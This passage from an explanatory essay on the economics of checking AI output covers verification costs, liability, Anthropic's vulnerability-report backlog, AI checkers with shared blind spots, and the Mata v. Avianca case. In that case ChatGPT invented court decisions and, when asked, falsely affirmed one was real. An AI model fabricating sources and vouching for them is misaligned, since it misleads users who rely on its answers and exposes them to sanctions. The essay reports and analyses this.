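More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top row, but nothing comparable moves them from the right column to the left. As a result, the runaway risk zone grows, and firms deploy unverified work there.

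Verification could also become more expensive if the people doing it have less experience. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour, the truth takes two hours to emerge, and her experience is 4 on some scale. Verification then costs $100 × 2 / 4 = $50. If people with half her experience replace her at the same wage, it costs $100, and a firm willing to pay $80 stops verifying even though the AI has not changed. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall because people gain it by doing the junior work that AI is taking over. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to others. This is evidence that fewer people are being trained, but it doesn't yet show that checkers have become worse at verification.

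Firms may also skip checks that would be worthwhile for everyone else. Under the rule for a single claim, if a report's publisher bears only a tenth of the loss from an accepted error, its own *L* is $2 instead of $20. Its threshold with passages then rises from 4.3% to about 40%. It would leave every claim between those thresholds unchecked, and its readers would bear most of the loss from any errors. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make the deployer bear more of the loss.

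### Software flaws and invented court cases

The best-documented backlog is in software security. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source programs, many of which volunteers maintain. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
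| The firms had confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers had received | 5,087 |
| Maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers had patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. The firms had examined only 17% of the candidates, and some of the flaws they had confirmed were still unreported because nobody had the capacity to report them. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. If those reports were wrong as often as the reviewed findings, nearly 190 were false alarms that maintainers had to identify themselves.

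There is some dispute about these numbers. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, spread over 113 programs. The dashboard's November total of 629 is about three times as high, but still only one in eight reports. VulnCheck also doubts the high share of confirmed findings, because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. Of five reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Some totals fell from October to November because Anthropic had found many duplicates among its reports.

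The ledger fits the prediction that AI output outgrows human checking, and it shows that some of the work falls to people who did not ask for it. It fits less well with the idea that verification is the only bottleneck, because confirmed flaws still need patches, which take time to write, test and release. The backlog also seems to depend on who has staff and a reason to use them. In an earlier update, Anthropic said that a release by the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies have to answer to paying customers for their flaws, while volunteers mostly do not.

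In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find them, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000. Looking up a case in a legal database takes perhaps two minutes, or $10 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. The search almost always shows whether a case exists, so checking a citation was worthwhile if the chance that it was invented was more than roughly $10 divided by $5,000, or 1 in 500.

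Checking the cases would therefore have taken little effort, and the lawyers would bear much of the loss from an error. They went wrong because the one who did the research believed that ChatGPT could not invent cases, which amounts to setting *p* to zero. He did ask ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* notes that misconduct cases like this have led to policies that make users responsible for the accuracy of AI answers. These policies raise the user's *L*, but they help only if users also estimate *p* realistically.

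### Can AI do the checking?

AI also makes verification cheaper, and Catalini and colleagues allow for this in their economic model by having an AI do the check whenever it costs less than an expert. They argue that the saving is largely illusory, because an AI with the same blind spots as the AI that made the claim will approve the same mistakes. However, they assume the size of this effect rather than measuring it.

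The results for OSVerify count against the strongest version of that argument. An AI filter removed most of the invalid solutions to competition problems, as known answers confirmed, and cut the experts' reading by more than half. Shared blind spots can still let many errors through. Suppose 100 claims in a batch are wrong and an AI checker catches 90% of ordinary errors. If none of the errors falls in a shared blind spot, 10 get through. If 40 do, the checker misses those 40 and 6 of the other 60, so 46 get through. Its reports look equally reassuring in both cases, so a person who reads only what the AI flags would never learn the difference. A random audit of the claims it passed would reveal it.

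Another difficulty is how the model defines human verification. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a test, the model classifies that check as ordinary automated work, and human verification is whatever remains. This makes human verification scarce almost by definition. The model does not settle the more important question of how much remains. Catalini and colleagues themselves point to mathematical proofs and protein folding as areas where people can easily check an answer without knowing how the AI found it.

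Leaving claims unchecked can be the right decision, for example if an AI is wrong about one claim in 100 and each error costs $20. But many small losses can add up. At $20 per error, an AI that writes 10,000 claims with a 4% error rate causes $8,000 of losses if nobody checks them, while a more accurate one that writes 100,000 claims with a 1% error rate causes $20,000. Hiring more people to read claims one by one would still cost more than it saved, because both error rates are below the 4.3% at which checking a claim with passages starts to pay. Cheaper checks would help, and so would audits that find a common cause behind many of the errors.
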